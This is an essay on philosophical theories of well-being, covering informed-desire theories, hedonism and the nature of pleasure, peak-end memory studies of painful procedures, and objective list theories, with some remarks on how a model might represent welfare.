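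Informed-desire theories have to allow for someone who really understands mathematics and still chooses counting grass, though most people may not. If we insist that she can't be fully informed because an informed person would see that mathematics is more worthwhile, we have included a fact about value in the information, which these theories rule out.

In Rawls's version, counting grass is the man's only pleasure, so a hedonist could agree that it is good for him. It is harder to accept that counting is good for the mathematician if she doesn't enjoy it and is merely determined to do it. Heathwood's distinction between choosing something and being drawn to it applies here too, because full information might leave her strongly disposed to count but not attracted to counting.

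Rawls accepted that the man's good is counting grass. Full information would not change this, because it corrects mistakes and an unusual taste is not a mistake. Anyone who hoped an informed-desire theory would exclude such tastes from welfare needs a different theory.

### Why idealize at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. We replace a watch's battery because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be as correct as an accurate one, and a new battery would be pointless. Likewise, if the monk's desires determine what is good for him, there is no reason to improve them. Enoch suspects that idealizers see that actual desires give the wrong answers and adjust the theory until it gives better ones.

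Sobel replies that the information is about the options, not about their value. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart imagines a happy marriage, but the marriage she would get is miserable, so in a sense she doesn't want that marriage. Informing her ensures that her desires are about the options as they really are, and a subjectivist can care about this without believing in any independent facts about her good. Sobel adds that anyone trying to rig a theory would hardly choose this one, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

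This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies less than Brandt and Railton asked for. It gives a reason to correct the woman's picture of the marriage, but no obvious reason to make her cleverer or to have her live through every other marriage she might have had. Sobel notes that David Lewis required only an accurate imagination, and Bernard Williams only an absence of false beliefs. These weaker requirements also avoid the worst of the problem with first kisses.

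Some subjectivists think that even modest idealizing goes too far. Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, describes a young man who longs to be a philosopher but doesn't clearly understand what the career involves. If he did, he would want to be a political activist instead, which doesn't interest him now. On Sobel's view, activism is good for him and philosophy isn't. Lemaire objects that informed-desire theories count things as good for people who are indifferent to them, which is subjectivists' own reason for rejecting objective list theories. He also thinks it is unacceptably paternalistic to disregard the young man's enthusiasm for philosophy.

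Sobel replies to the first objection that people don't ordinarily feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask on the grounds that the resulting desires would be alien. The comparison suits the monk better than the young man, who gets annoyed when anyone tries to tell him about the career. As for paternalism, an idealizer can hold that we should respect the young man's choice because it is his to make, even if it turns out badly for him.

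Eden Lin argues in "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize" (2019) that subjectivists can rely on actual desires instead of idealized ones. On Lin's proposal, Same World Subjectivism, how good something would be for you depends on your attitudes in the situation where you have it. Suppose you don't want pineapple now but would like it if you ate it. On this view, eating it would be good for you. If the woman married her sweetheart, she would soon stop wanting to be married to him, so the marriage would soon stop being good for her. The monk's present ignorance doesn't matter either, because we can compare how much he would want each life while living it.

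Lin's proposal explains these cases without an adviser, so it avoids the objections about what an adviser could know. It differs from Sobel's view when someone never finds out the truth. Suppose a veteran treasures a medal for bravery that the army sent him by mistake. He wants it and has it for the rest of his life, so on Lin's view it seems to be good for him. On Sobel's view it isn't, if he would stop wanting it once he learned of the mistake. Lin's proposal also doesn't rule out the complacency pill, which works by changing what you would want in your new life.

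*Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) questions the motive all these subjectivists share, the idea that a person's good must fit the person, which underlies Railton's resonance constraint. To support subjectivism, a statement of this idea must be distinct from subjectivism itself, exclude rival theories, and be explicit rather than metaphorical. The paper argues that no statement meets all three criteria. The problem is especially awkward for informed-desire theorists. If they hold that a person's good must appeal to him as he is now, they rule out gardening as good for the monk. If they require only that it would appeal to him under suitable conditions, many objectivists can agree, since they expect that anyone who properly understood friendship would want it.

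An informed-desire theorist could let the actual person decide whether his informed self has authority over him. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that hypothetical selves have no authority over people who don't choose to grant it. If the monk cares what he would think after a year in the garden, he has a reason to take his adviser seriously. But then the adviser's authority comes from the monk's actual attitudes, and a monk who didn't care would have no such reason.

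### Is this an objective list in disguise?

According to the encyclopedia, a desire theory must count only desires that people actually have. If the monk does not want to garden now but would if fully informed, giving him a spade today satisfies none of his desires. A theory on which the spade benefits him anyway "amounts to an objective list theory with a desire-based epistemology". On such a theory, his hypothetical desire is only a way of finding out what is good for him.

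This is a fair description of a theory that treats informed desires as evidence, but in Railton's theory the adviser's wishes are supposed to make things good for $S$. The encyclopedia allows that someone might hold such a view, but classes it as a theory about the nature of goodness, not a desire theory of wellbeing. Still, "objective list" is a misleading name for it. Counting grass would stop being good for the mathematician if her informed desires changed, whereas an item on an objective list would still be good for her whatever she came to want.

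The harder question is whether a hypothetical desire belongs to the monk at all. Just as a vase can be fragile without ever breaking, it may be true of the monk now, because of his temperament, that he would take to gardening. His good would then depend on what he is like, but not on any desire he has yet formed. This is plausible if becoming informed takes a year in a garden, but much less plausible if it takes living a thousand lives, because what he wanted afterwards might reflect those lives far more than his present temperament. The encyclopedia's objection therefore becomes stronger as the idealization becomes more extreme.

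### Predicting a desire that nobody has

A model that represents welfare on this theory would have to represent both what the monk would want if he knew all three lives and whether the actual monk gets what his informed self would choose for him. No recorded report contains the informed monk's answer, because the informed monk doesn't exist.

A model could learn something from other people's reports, since former monks have presumably described what it was like to leave. But the people who have tried something are often those who expected to like it. Suppose that 20 monks out of 100 have always longed to garden and leave to do so, and that 18 of them are glad. Of the 80 who never considered it, 24 would be glad if they tried. A model that relied on the reports of those who left would give the orphan monk a 90 percent chance of wanting to garden. He is one of the 80, so the right figure is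 30 percent. The model needs to predict the effect of informing this monk rather than what informed people say.

If we idealize only modestly, what a person would want if fully informed is closer to a predicted report under better conditions than to a separate concept of welfare. We could use the model to predict what the monk would say after a year in each of the three jobs, correct for politeness and confusion, and treat the result as his informed preference. We could even test the prediction by having him spend a year in each job. The model would need good representations of desires and of how experience changes them, but no additional variable for welfare. Its prediction could still differ greatly from a prediction of what the monk would say today, which is that he wants to stay.

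Claims about what a person would want with full information can't be tested this way. Two models could predict every answer people will ever give and still differ in their predictions of what Railton's adviser would want, so their accuracy about those answers would give no reason to trust one over the other.

The commenter who compared welfare to baldness also suggests a way to do without the adviser. If people's desires change in regular ways as they learn more, the changes probably have causes, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, together with the features of human psychology that make us respond to them. Someone who understood those causes could consult them instead of the adviser. A model might do the same, and predict that the monk would want to garden based on its representation of how much he would enjoy it. A hedonist would then say that gardening is good for the monk because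 he would enjoy it, and that his informed desire only tracks that enjoyment.

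## Is pleasure independent of what people think and say about it?

Hedonists care about the monk's enjoyment because they think only pleasure is good in itself for people, and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself for them. Heathwood traces hedonism back to Carvaka in India around 600 BCE and Aristippus in Greece around 400 BCE. Although "hedonist" usually means someone devoted to food and sex, philosophical hedonists have often recommended intellectual pleasures, which are more reliable and have fewer painful side effects.

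Historically, the most popular argument for hedonism was that people never want anything for its own sake except their own pleasure. Hardly anyone now accepts this argument, because people seem to want many other things for their own sake too. It also relies on the premise that only what people want for its own sake is good for them, which is a premise of the desire theory. A better reason to be a hedonist is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it.

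Hedonism ties welfare to people's attitudes more or less closely, depending on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a sensation, as an itch is, someone could have it without wanting or liking it, and hedonists would have to say that it benefits that person anyway. Hedonism would then be an objective theory, open to Railton's objection about alienation. But if pleasure consists in wanting or liking something, nobody can be indifferent to their own pleasure, and hedonism is a subjective theory.

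### What pleasures have in common

Eating chocolate, listening to 80s pop-rock and getting a back massage are all pleasant. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* uses these examples to introduce the two main accounts of why. On the felt-quality theory, they are pleasant because of how they feel, while on the attitudinal theory, it is because of our attitude toward them.

The usual argument against the felt-quality theory, known as the heterogeneity problem, is that pleasures don't seem to have any feeling in common. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, compares relaxing in a hot tub, receiving an ovation and working on a crossword puzzle, and finds no sensation common to all three. He adds that the theory doesn't explain why pleasure and pain are opposites, since feelings can differ without being opposites, as with a middle C on a piano and an F sharp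 on a banjo.

In *The feels good theory of pleasure*, Smuts (2011) replies that what the experiences have in common is that they all feel good. Roger Crisp compares pleasures to colors. Red and blue look very different, and we can't pick out an ingredient that they share, but both are plainly colors. Similarly, the pleasures of crosswords and hot tubs may share a quality even if we can't find a common ingredient. As for opposites, a felt-quality theorist could point to warmth and cold, which seem opposite whether or not anyone wants either. The variety of pleasures therefore counts against the idea that pleasure is a separate sensation accompanying the taste or the music, but it doesn't rule out a more general quality of feeling good.

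### Wanting the sensation

Heathwood thinks, roughly, that a sensation is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it for its own sake. "For its own sake" is one of several qualifications the basic idea needs. Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is not a pleasure.

Even that is not enough. Suppose a man longs to taste a sugary cereal he loved as a child, finds a box, and discovers that it is now far too sweet for him. He wanted that kind of taste for its own sake and he got it, but he doesn't enjoy it. Requiring him to want the taste while he is having it doesn't solve the problem either, since someone might long for the smell of roses while smelling roses without realizing it. The solution is to require a desire about the particular sensation, which the person must be directly aware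 of:

$$S \text{ is a pleasure at } t \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{at } t \text{, its subject wants } S \text{ itself, for its own sake, to be occurring}$$

The man wanted a certain kind of taste, but he doesn't want this taste now that it is in his mouth. The definition also allows for pleasant surprises, such as the scent of flowers when we walk past a garden, because the desire doesn't have to come before the sensation.

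If pleasure is a sensation we want to have, its opposite is a sensation we want not to have. This opposite can't be pain, because people also want itches and nausea to stop, and these are not exactly painful. Heathwood therefore offers a theory of unpleasantness rather than pain, and argues that unpleasantness is what matters in ethics anyway. A torturer who used only itchy sweaters and rotten food, and never caused pain, would still be doing what the rule against inflicting pain is meant to forbid.

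Fred Feldman, another philosopher of pleasure, objects with the example of a scientist who spins around to make himself dizzy for his research. The scientist gradually loses interest in the research but keeps spinning because he now wants the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks the dizziness might still not be a pleasure. Heathwood replies that if the scientist is attracted to the feeling itself, it is hard to deny that he likes it. We may resist this only because we dislike dizziness ourselves. Similarly, Heathwood's mother finds spicy food painful, but she would be wrong to conclude that he doesn't enjoy vindaloo.

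A more troubling objection is that the theory seems to get the explanation backwards, since most of us would say that we want the sensations of a massage because they are pleasant. Heathwood can accept that people book massages because they expect them to be pleasant, which on his theory means they expect to want the sensations when they have them. But he holds that during the massage, the wanting makes the sensations pleasant, and he admits that this is the less intuitive answer. He thinks it is worth accepting because the alternatives either leave pleasantness unexplained or explain it by appeal to value.

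*The dilemma for attitude theories of pleasure* presents two options, depending on whether the relevant attitude has a feel of its own. If it doesn't, pleasure can be completely independent of how an experience feels. Someone could enjoy an experience that felt exactly as agony feels to us, because they had the right attitude toward it. If the attitude does have a feel, pleasures have a feeling in common after all, and the heterogeneity problem is no longer a reason to reject the felt-quality theory. The second option seems more plausible, because it is hard to believe that an experience just like agony could be a pleasure, but it leaves less of pleasure to be explained by the attitude.

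### Being pleased without feeling anything

People can be pleased about something without having any pleasant sensation. Heathwood, for example, says he is pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series even when he feels nothing pleasant. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Feldman bases hedonism on this attitude, which he calls attitudinal pleasure. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that every pleasure involves an attitude of taking pleasure in something, but that no distinctive sensation is common to them all. He counts this attitude, not pleasant sensation, as good in itself.

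Feldman's view that pleasure is an attitude solves the heterogeneity problem, since one attitude can have many objects. But in *The Nature of Pleasure*, Mason (2007) finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything. She suggests Feldman could keep most of his theory if he said taking pleasure in something has a feel.

Hedonism could belong almost anywhere in a ranking of theories by how much they defer to the subject, depending on what pleasure is. It defers least if pleasure is a felt quality, more if pleasure requires wanting a sensation, and perhaps most if being pleased about something is enough. A woman might be pleased about her promotion but feel nothing when she thinks about it. If being pleased still makes her life go better, her pleasure is hard to distinguish from a favorable opinion of the promotion, and Feldman's hedonism comes close to the life satisfaction theory.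 If it does not, the benefit of pleasure seems to depend on feeling.

### The things people take pleasure in

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, but they agree that nothing else is good in itself for people. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, also gives pleasant feeling a central role, but he holds that the things we take pleasure in are themselves good for us. If a man takes pleasure in having a cat, having the cat is good for him, in addition to the pleasure he gets from it.

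Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares somehow caused a man to feel pleasure while he was thinking about lunch, he would not be taking pleasure in solar flares. With this definition, the theory has two parts:

$$p \text{ is good for } S \text{ because of } S\text{'s attitude} \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ is disposed to take pleasure in } p$$

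$$p \text{ is bad for } S \text{ because of } S\text{'s attitude} \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ is disposed to take displeasure in } p$$

The theory needs both parts because liking an outcome is different from disliking its absence. Pallies imagines two violinists at a party who never find out whether the guests are listening. Newbie expects the guests to ignore her and would be thrilled to have their attention. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Both would rather have an attentive audience. But having one is very good for Newbie and makes little difference to Diva, while being ignored is very bad for Diva and makes little difference to Newbie. A desire theory that counted only how strongly each woman wants the guests to listen would miss this difference.

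In one example, Clara's partner is having an affair that she never finds out about. A hedonist who looks only at her experience finds nothing wrong, but on Pallies's view the affair is bad for her because she would be disposed to take displeasure in it. She also takes pleasure in having a faithful partner, but she doesn't have one, so her life lacks that good.

On this view, judging something good is not enough to make it good for you. Eva's parents always told her that walking to work through the park was better than walking through the city. She still believes that these walks are good for her, and values them, but has never taken any pleasure in them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if this belief slowly faded and she forgot ever having had it. This is a good counterexample to Dorsey's judgment subjectivism, although it might be less convincing if Eva had organized her whole life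 around something she valued but did not enjoy.

David Chalmers imagines more extreme versions of such lives. His "philosophical Vulcans" are conscious and want to advance science and help those around them, but they never feel pleasure or displeasure. Pallies denies that their attitudes make anything good for them. He compares a Vulcan looking for rare flowers to someone who behaves the same way but whose experience is like placidly watching a film of the search. He argues that neither really cares about finding the flowers, and that anyone who disagrees needs to say what kind of feeling the Vulcan has that the film-watcher lacks. He allows that there may be objective goods, so a Vulcan's discoveries might benefit it for reasons other than its attitudes.

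### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. You might seem to be writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You wouldn't know you were on the machine, and it would never break down. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

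People's reluctance to plug into the experience machine doesn't by itself refute hedonism. Someone might refuse because their children would lose a parent. Hedonists can accept that many people want things other than their own welfare, because hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, not of what they want. It is also unclear what people are responding to when they answer surveys about the machine.

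In "How to Use the Experience Machine" (2016), Eden Lin recommends a better argument, one that compares two lives and leaves out the choice of whether to enter the machine. Suppose one woman writes a great novel and has loving friends, and another has exactly the same experiences on the machine. If hedonism is true and pleasure depends only on what happens in experience, their lives go equally well. Many people judge that the first woman's life goes better for her. If they are right, this kind of hedonism is false.

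Some hedonists reply that the two women's experiences differ, because really writing a novel is a different experience from only seeming to. This reply assumes that facts outside the mind can determine the content of mental states. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if such facts can change an experience without the person being able to tell, it is unclear why they can't affect her welfare directly. Feldman considers another option, that pleasure in something real is worth more than pleasure in something false. In the version that Pallies describes, true pleasures are ten times as good as false ones. This makes the real novelist much better off, but it is hard to explain why truth should multiply the value of pleasure if truth has no value of its own.

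In their most promising reply, hedonists accept that most of us prefer the novelist's life, and explain this preference without assuming that it is correct. People who constantly try to maximize their own pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a book. We enjoy our lives more if we think that friendship and achievement matter for their own sake, so we might have this belief even if hedonism were true. Our preference for the novelist's life would then be weaker evidence against hedonism. But the same explanation would apply if friendship really did matter for its own sake, so it doesn't support hedonism either.

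Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that something besides experience matters. It doesn't show whether the woman on the machine is missing satisfied desires, real achievements, or the things she takes pleasure in. Nor does it show that her pleasure is worthless. It is equally a problem for the bare life satisfaction theory, because she would judge that her life was going superbly.

### Can people be wrong about their own pleasure?

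The woman on the machine is wrong about her novel, but not about how much she is enjoying herself. Many philosophers have thought that nobody could be wrong about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on pleasure describes the traditional picture of pleasure as a simple feeling that we know directly in momentary experience. Saul Kripke argued influentially for a similar view of pain. Something can look like water without being water, but anything that feels like pain is pain. So it seems that nobody could be mistaken about whether they are in pain.

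Dan Haybron argues in "Do We Know How Happy We Are?" (2007) that people can be seriously mistaken about how pleasant their experience is. In one example, you live with a whining refrigerator and eventually stop noticing the noise. When it suddenly stops, you realize that it was obnoxious and that you have a headache. Haybron concludes that you were having an unpleasant experience without knowing it. He thinks moods are especially easy to miss, because mild anxiety or low spirits can affect your whole experience for months without standing out the way a pain in the foot does.

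One could object that the noise wasn't unpleasant while nobody noticed it, and that the silence was pleasant only by contrast. Your own testimony can't settle this, since you are describing the noise after it stopped. The headache is better evidence, and so is any snapping at people you did that afternoon. But such signs show only that the noise affected you, and it may have done so without being part of your experience.

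Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), arguing that people often make mistakes about their current experience even when they attend to it carefully. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes, he looks for the anger and sincerely denies it, but he is wrong. She judges his mood more accurately from his face than he does by introspection. He also argues that most people overestimate how wide an area they see clearly at any moment. If they keep their eyes fixed straight ahead and move a playing card in from one side, they can't tell which card it is until it is almost in front of them. If people can be wrong about something as constant as their own visual experience, they can presumably be wrong about their moods.

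Schwitzgebel complains that defenders of privileged access rely on favorable examples, such as severe pain. It is hard to imagine someone mistakenly believing that they have a terrible toothache, but people may be unable to tell whether they enjoyed their commute while they were thinking about something else. Even if whatever feels like pain is pain, as Kripke's point implies, people can still fail to notice how something feels, or describe it badly.

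Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) gives a reason to expect some ignorance even in attentive people. To adapt his argument, suppose a man is lying in a bath that cools so slowly that he can't detect any change from one second to the next. The bath is delightful at first and unpleasant an hour later, so there is a last second at which it is still pleasant. If he believes then that it is pleasant, he will be almost as confident a second later, when the belief is false. A belief that could so easily have been wrong doesn't seem to be knowledge, so in that last second he is enjoying the bath without knowing it. This argument shows only that people can be ignorant in borderline cases, whereas Haybron needs errors that last for months.

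How people can be wrong about pleasure also depends on what pleasure is. On Heathwood's theory, a sensation is a pleasure only if the person is directly aware of it and wants it, but they might not realize that they want it. Mistakes about what we want are familiar, so his theory makes errors about pleasure easier to understand.

These arguments also cast doubt on the hedonist's suggestion that people judge their lives correctly, just as they do their pains. If Haybron is right, someone who pays attention and answers honestly can still be wrong about how pleasant an ordinary week was.

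### Remembered pain

Even someone who knows exactly how each moment feels has to rely on memory to assess a longer period. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues tested this in 1993 by asking people to put a hand in painfully cold water. In one trial, the water was at 14°C for 60 seconds. The other began the same way, but the experimenters then gradually warmed the water to 15°C over another 30 seconds, which most people still found painful (Armitage, 2025, *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*). Nearly 70 percent chose to repeat the longer trial, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013). Participants also said that it had been less painful overall, and some thought that it had been shorter.

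In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in hospital patients. They recorded pain in real time from 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. Afterwards they asked the patients to rate the total pain. These ratings were strongly correlated with the worst pain and with the pain in the last three minutes, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. Procedures varied greatly in length, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad, which psychologists call duration neglect.

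*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) used a randomized trial of 682 patients to test whether changing the end of the procedure would change how they remembered it, which a correlation can't show. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients reported average pain of 1.7 out of 10 in the last three minutes, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group. In the group with the longer ending, 8.3 percent ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, compared with 14 percent in the other group.

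More pain can leave a less unpleasant memory. Suppose a patient rates pain once a minute, and later rates the whole episode at the average of the ratings for the worst minute and the last one.

| Procedure | Pain in each minute | Total pain | Average pain | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2, 5, 8, 7 | 22 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Extended | 2, 5, 8, 7, 4, 3, 1 | 30 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The extended procedure contains all the pain of the standard one and 8 units more, but the patient later rates the pain at 4.5 instead of 7.5. A hedonist who considers only the procedure itself has to say that the extension made the patient worse off. If asked which procedure to repeat, the patient would probably choose the extended one.

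The trial did not show that extending the procedure increased total pain. The extended procedures took less than a minute longer on average, and average pain was slightly lower, at 3.5 compared with 3.7. Multiplying average pain by average length gives roughly 97 for the extended group and 99 for the standard group. The cold-water experiment is better evidence on this point, because its longer trial included all of the shorter one.

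The peak-end rule is also too simple. In the trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, remembered discomfort correlated most strongly with average pain, at 0.56. The correlation was 0.44 for the peak, 0.33 for the end, about the same for the beginning, and only 0.10 for duration. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, researchers added two minutes of easier exercise to the end of a stress test for 47 people. The worst breathlessness explained 43 percent of the variation in what they recalled, and including the end explained no more. Duration neglect doesn't depend on the rule being exactly right. In the example above, the patient would still remember less pain if memory followed the average, which falls from 5.5 to 4.3.

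Duration neglect occurs with pleasant experiences as well as painful ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, found it in two experiments, with 32 and 96 people, using both pleasant and unpleasant film clips. But people may assess ordinary days differently. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which people's average feeling during a day, weighted by time, best predicted how they rated it, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Memories of a single short, intense procedure may therefore tell us little about how well people remember a year.

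The colonoscopy patients may not have made a mistake. When asked to rate "total discomfort", they may have rated how bad the procedure was, not its total pain over time, so a longer procedure need not get a higher rating. Misreading the question might explain some of the ratings, but it can't explain why some people thought the longer cold-water trial was shorter. Sedatives could also have affected patients' memories, although duration still had little effect on the ratings of patients who had no sedatives.

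Doctors might use a gentler ending to encourage people to come back for screening. In the trial, 53 percent of the extended group returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the standard group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and findings. Armitage argues that prolonging a painful procedure without telling patients fails to respect their autonomy and may harm them, although telling them might spoil the effect. If only remembered judgments counted toward welfare, it would be hard to explain how the extra pain harmed them.

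### Is there one quantity to find?

To represent welfare as a hedonist understands it, a model would need a variable for how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is at each moment. This variable must be separate from what the person notices, remembers and reports. It would help the model predict when a patient will wince or ask the doctor to stop, and what the patient will remember.

Hedonists usually take welfare to be the sum of these momentary values, but if duration has little effect on what people remember or choose, the sum does little to help predict either. A model could therefore represent the pain of each minute of a colonoscopy accurately without ever computing the total. We could add the model's values ourselves, but only if they showed how much more one minute hurt than another, not just which hurt more.

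Pleasure and displeasure may not belong on one scale. Heathwood thinks they do, since he explains them by desire and aversion, which we can weigh against each other. Pallies discusses Romeo's longing for Juliet, which is sweet when he imagines being with her and painful when he thinks of her absence. A single number for Romeo's experience might be near zero, the same as for someone who feels nothing. A model would need separate variables for pleasure and displeasure to tell the two people apart.

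One sign of pleasure can also be present without another, as Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking suggests. Pallies notes that Berridge doesn't equate this kind of wanting with ordinary desire, and that it isn't clear whether this kind of liking is the same as conscious pleasure. A model that learned about pleasure mainly from what people pursue could learn a variable for motivation instead of pleasure, and classify an addict's cravings as enjoyment.

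Even if hedonists could measure pleasure perfectly, they would disagree about what to add up. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which has only the faintest pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, a long enough oyster life would be better. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of higher quality, so that no amount of the oyster's pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Bentham and Mill could agree about how every moment of both lives felt and still disagree about which life was better, so a model that predicted those feelings perfectly would not settle their disagreement.

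## Are some things good for people whatever they think, or only if they also care about them?

Mill thought that some pleasures were nobler than others and therefore more valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why he didn't say that nobility itself makes things good. Someone who says this is no longer a hedonist, and might think that reading Shakespeare benefits a man who doesn't enjoy it and never wanted to. Objective list theorists accept such conclusions about the things on their lists.

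### Which goods involve an attitude?

Some usual items on these lists already involve caring about something. Two people who feel no affection for each other aren't friends, and people can't achieve something they never aimed at. All six items on Fletcher's list involve attitudes in this way. Knowledge doesn't, since people can know things that don't interest them, and Fletcher suggests a reason for leaving it off. When knowledge seems good for someone, the benefit may come from reaching a goal they had set or from exercising an intellectual virtue, in which case listing knowledge separately would count the same benefit twice.

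A good can involve an attitude even if the person has no favorable attitude toward the good itself. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to say that it is good for him, even if pleasure partly consists in wanting a sensation. So on Fletcher's list, a person's life can go well even if they think everything on the list is worthless, though not if they care about nothing.

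Fletcher leaves open how much each of the six goods counts. They might count equally, or a life might need some of them, such as friendship, to be good at all. His list includes only what is good for people, so a full theory would also need to cover what is bad for them.

### Henry and the insects

In an example of Heathwood's, Henry reads a philosophy book that persuades him that knowledge is one of the things that make life good. He wants a good life, so he works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. He has no use for any of it, can't summon any enthusiasm for it, and never will. He says it "does nothing for me", and Heathwood expects readers to agree with him. If Henry is right, knowledge isn't good in itself for everyone who has it.

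Taking knowledge off the list doesn't solve the problem, because Heathwood can construct a similar case for any good that people can have without caring about it. Someone might dutifully move to a state with fewer laws to have more freedom, and find that she doesn't care about having it.

Every item on Fletcher's list involves an attitude, but the list still seems to imply that Henry gained something. He set out to learn about insects and succeeded, which looks like an achievement. Aiming at something is an attitude, but people can aim at things without feeling any warmth toward them. To agree that Henry gained nothing, Fletcher would have to say that achievements count only if people care about the goal for its own sake, not just as a means to a better life.

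An objectivist could instead say that Henry learned the wrong things. In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard discusses Brad Hooker's suggestion that knowledge benefits people when it is important. Knowing the structure of the universe matters more than knowing some elementary mathematics, which matters more than knowing Audrey Hepburn's favorite color. Knowing the number of joints in a beetle's leg may not matter much. If Henry had come to understand how life evolved, it would be less obvious that he had gained nothing, even if he remained unmoved.

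In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) goes further and denies that people need any particular attitude toward something to benefit from it. His example, which *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) discusses, is Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it adds nothing to her life because she has unreflectively accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks her life is still better for her than an otherwise identical life without the poem. In his view, people who disagree are confusing the claim that it is usually harder to benefit from something you don't value with the claim that it is impossible.

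Samantha's case is more persuasive than Henry's, because she is making a mistake and Henry doesn't seem to be. But our admiration for the poem may affect our judgment of how well off she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion by Stephen Darwall that might help separate that admiration from our judgment of her welfare. He thinks what is good for a person is what someone who cares about her ought to want for her sake. A friend of Samantha's might be glad the poem exists, but doubt that she would have lost anything if another poet had written it.

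Arneson also imagines Samantha, a Stoic who deeply loves someone who loves her back, but believes that such attachments make life worse. She neither endorses nor wants the relationship, but Arneson thinks it is still good for her. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, replies that she can't deeply love someone unless she endorses the relationship in some way. Perhaps she endorses it in how she feels and acts, and rejects it only in her philosophy. If so, the example suggests that love can benefit people who judge that it doesn't, but not that it can benefit people who have no favorable attitude toward it.

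### Is the list arbitrary?

People may want to know why friendship is on the list and fame isn't. Fletcher replies that all explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for us, nor can desire theorists about getting what we want. This is a fair reply, but hedonists leave only one good unexplained, while Fletcher leaves six unexplained, along with how much each one counts.

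Reichlin tries to do better. He holds that the things on the list are good because they are desirable, and that something is desirable if it meets five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it.
- The satisfaction it gives them lasts.
- People who have it and haven't noticed its benefits can come to appreciate them.
- People miss it badly when they lose it.

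Revenge does not qualify as a good because the satisfaction soon fades. Health qualifies because people who hardly notice being healthy do notice when they fall ill. Reichlin arrives at six main goods: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health.

These conditions haven't produced agreement. Reichlin says knowledge is on every list, but it isn't on Fletcher's. Fletcher includes pleasure, which Reichlin doubts is an objective good because the satisfaction it gives generally doesn't last. Only friendship and achievement are on both lists.

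It is also unclear whether the conditions explain why things are good or only help us recognize them. Reichlin insists that people's desires reveal which things are good but don't make them good. Yet he also says that desirability makes things good, and his conditions for desirability are mostly about what people want, enjoy and miss. If friendship is good for Henry because it meets those conditions, then his good depends on attitudes, though mostly on other people's. Reichlin answers that desirability rests on human nature. On his view, friendship suits us because we are social animals, and people's desire for it is evidence of this.

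Perfectionists hold that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. Aristotle, for example, argued that using reason is the characteristic activity of human beings, so our good consists in using it well. This explains why knowledge might be good for us. Heathwood describes a case of Thomas Nagel's in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all the desires he has left. Nagel thinks the injury is a severe misfortune for the man himself, and a perfectionist can say this is because he has lost the abilities most central to being human.

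Perfectionists can also disagree with other objectivists about what benefits people. Reichlin discusses an example of William Lauinger's, in which your friend defends you when others belittle you behind your back. If friendship is on the list of goods, this seems to benefit you even if you never hear about it. Lauinger thinks it doesn't benefit you directly, because it doesn't exercise or develop any of your capacities. Reichlin thinks it does benefit you, because a friend who kept quiet would have been disloyal and your friendship would not have been genuine.

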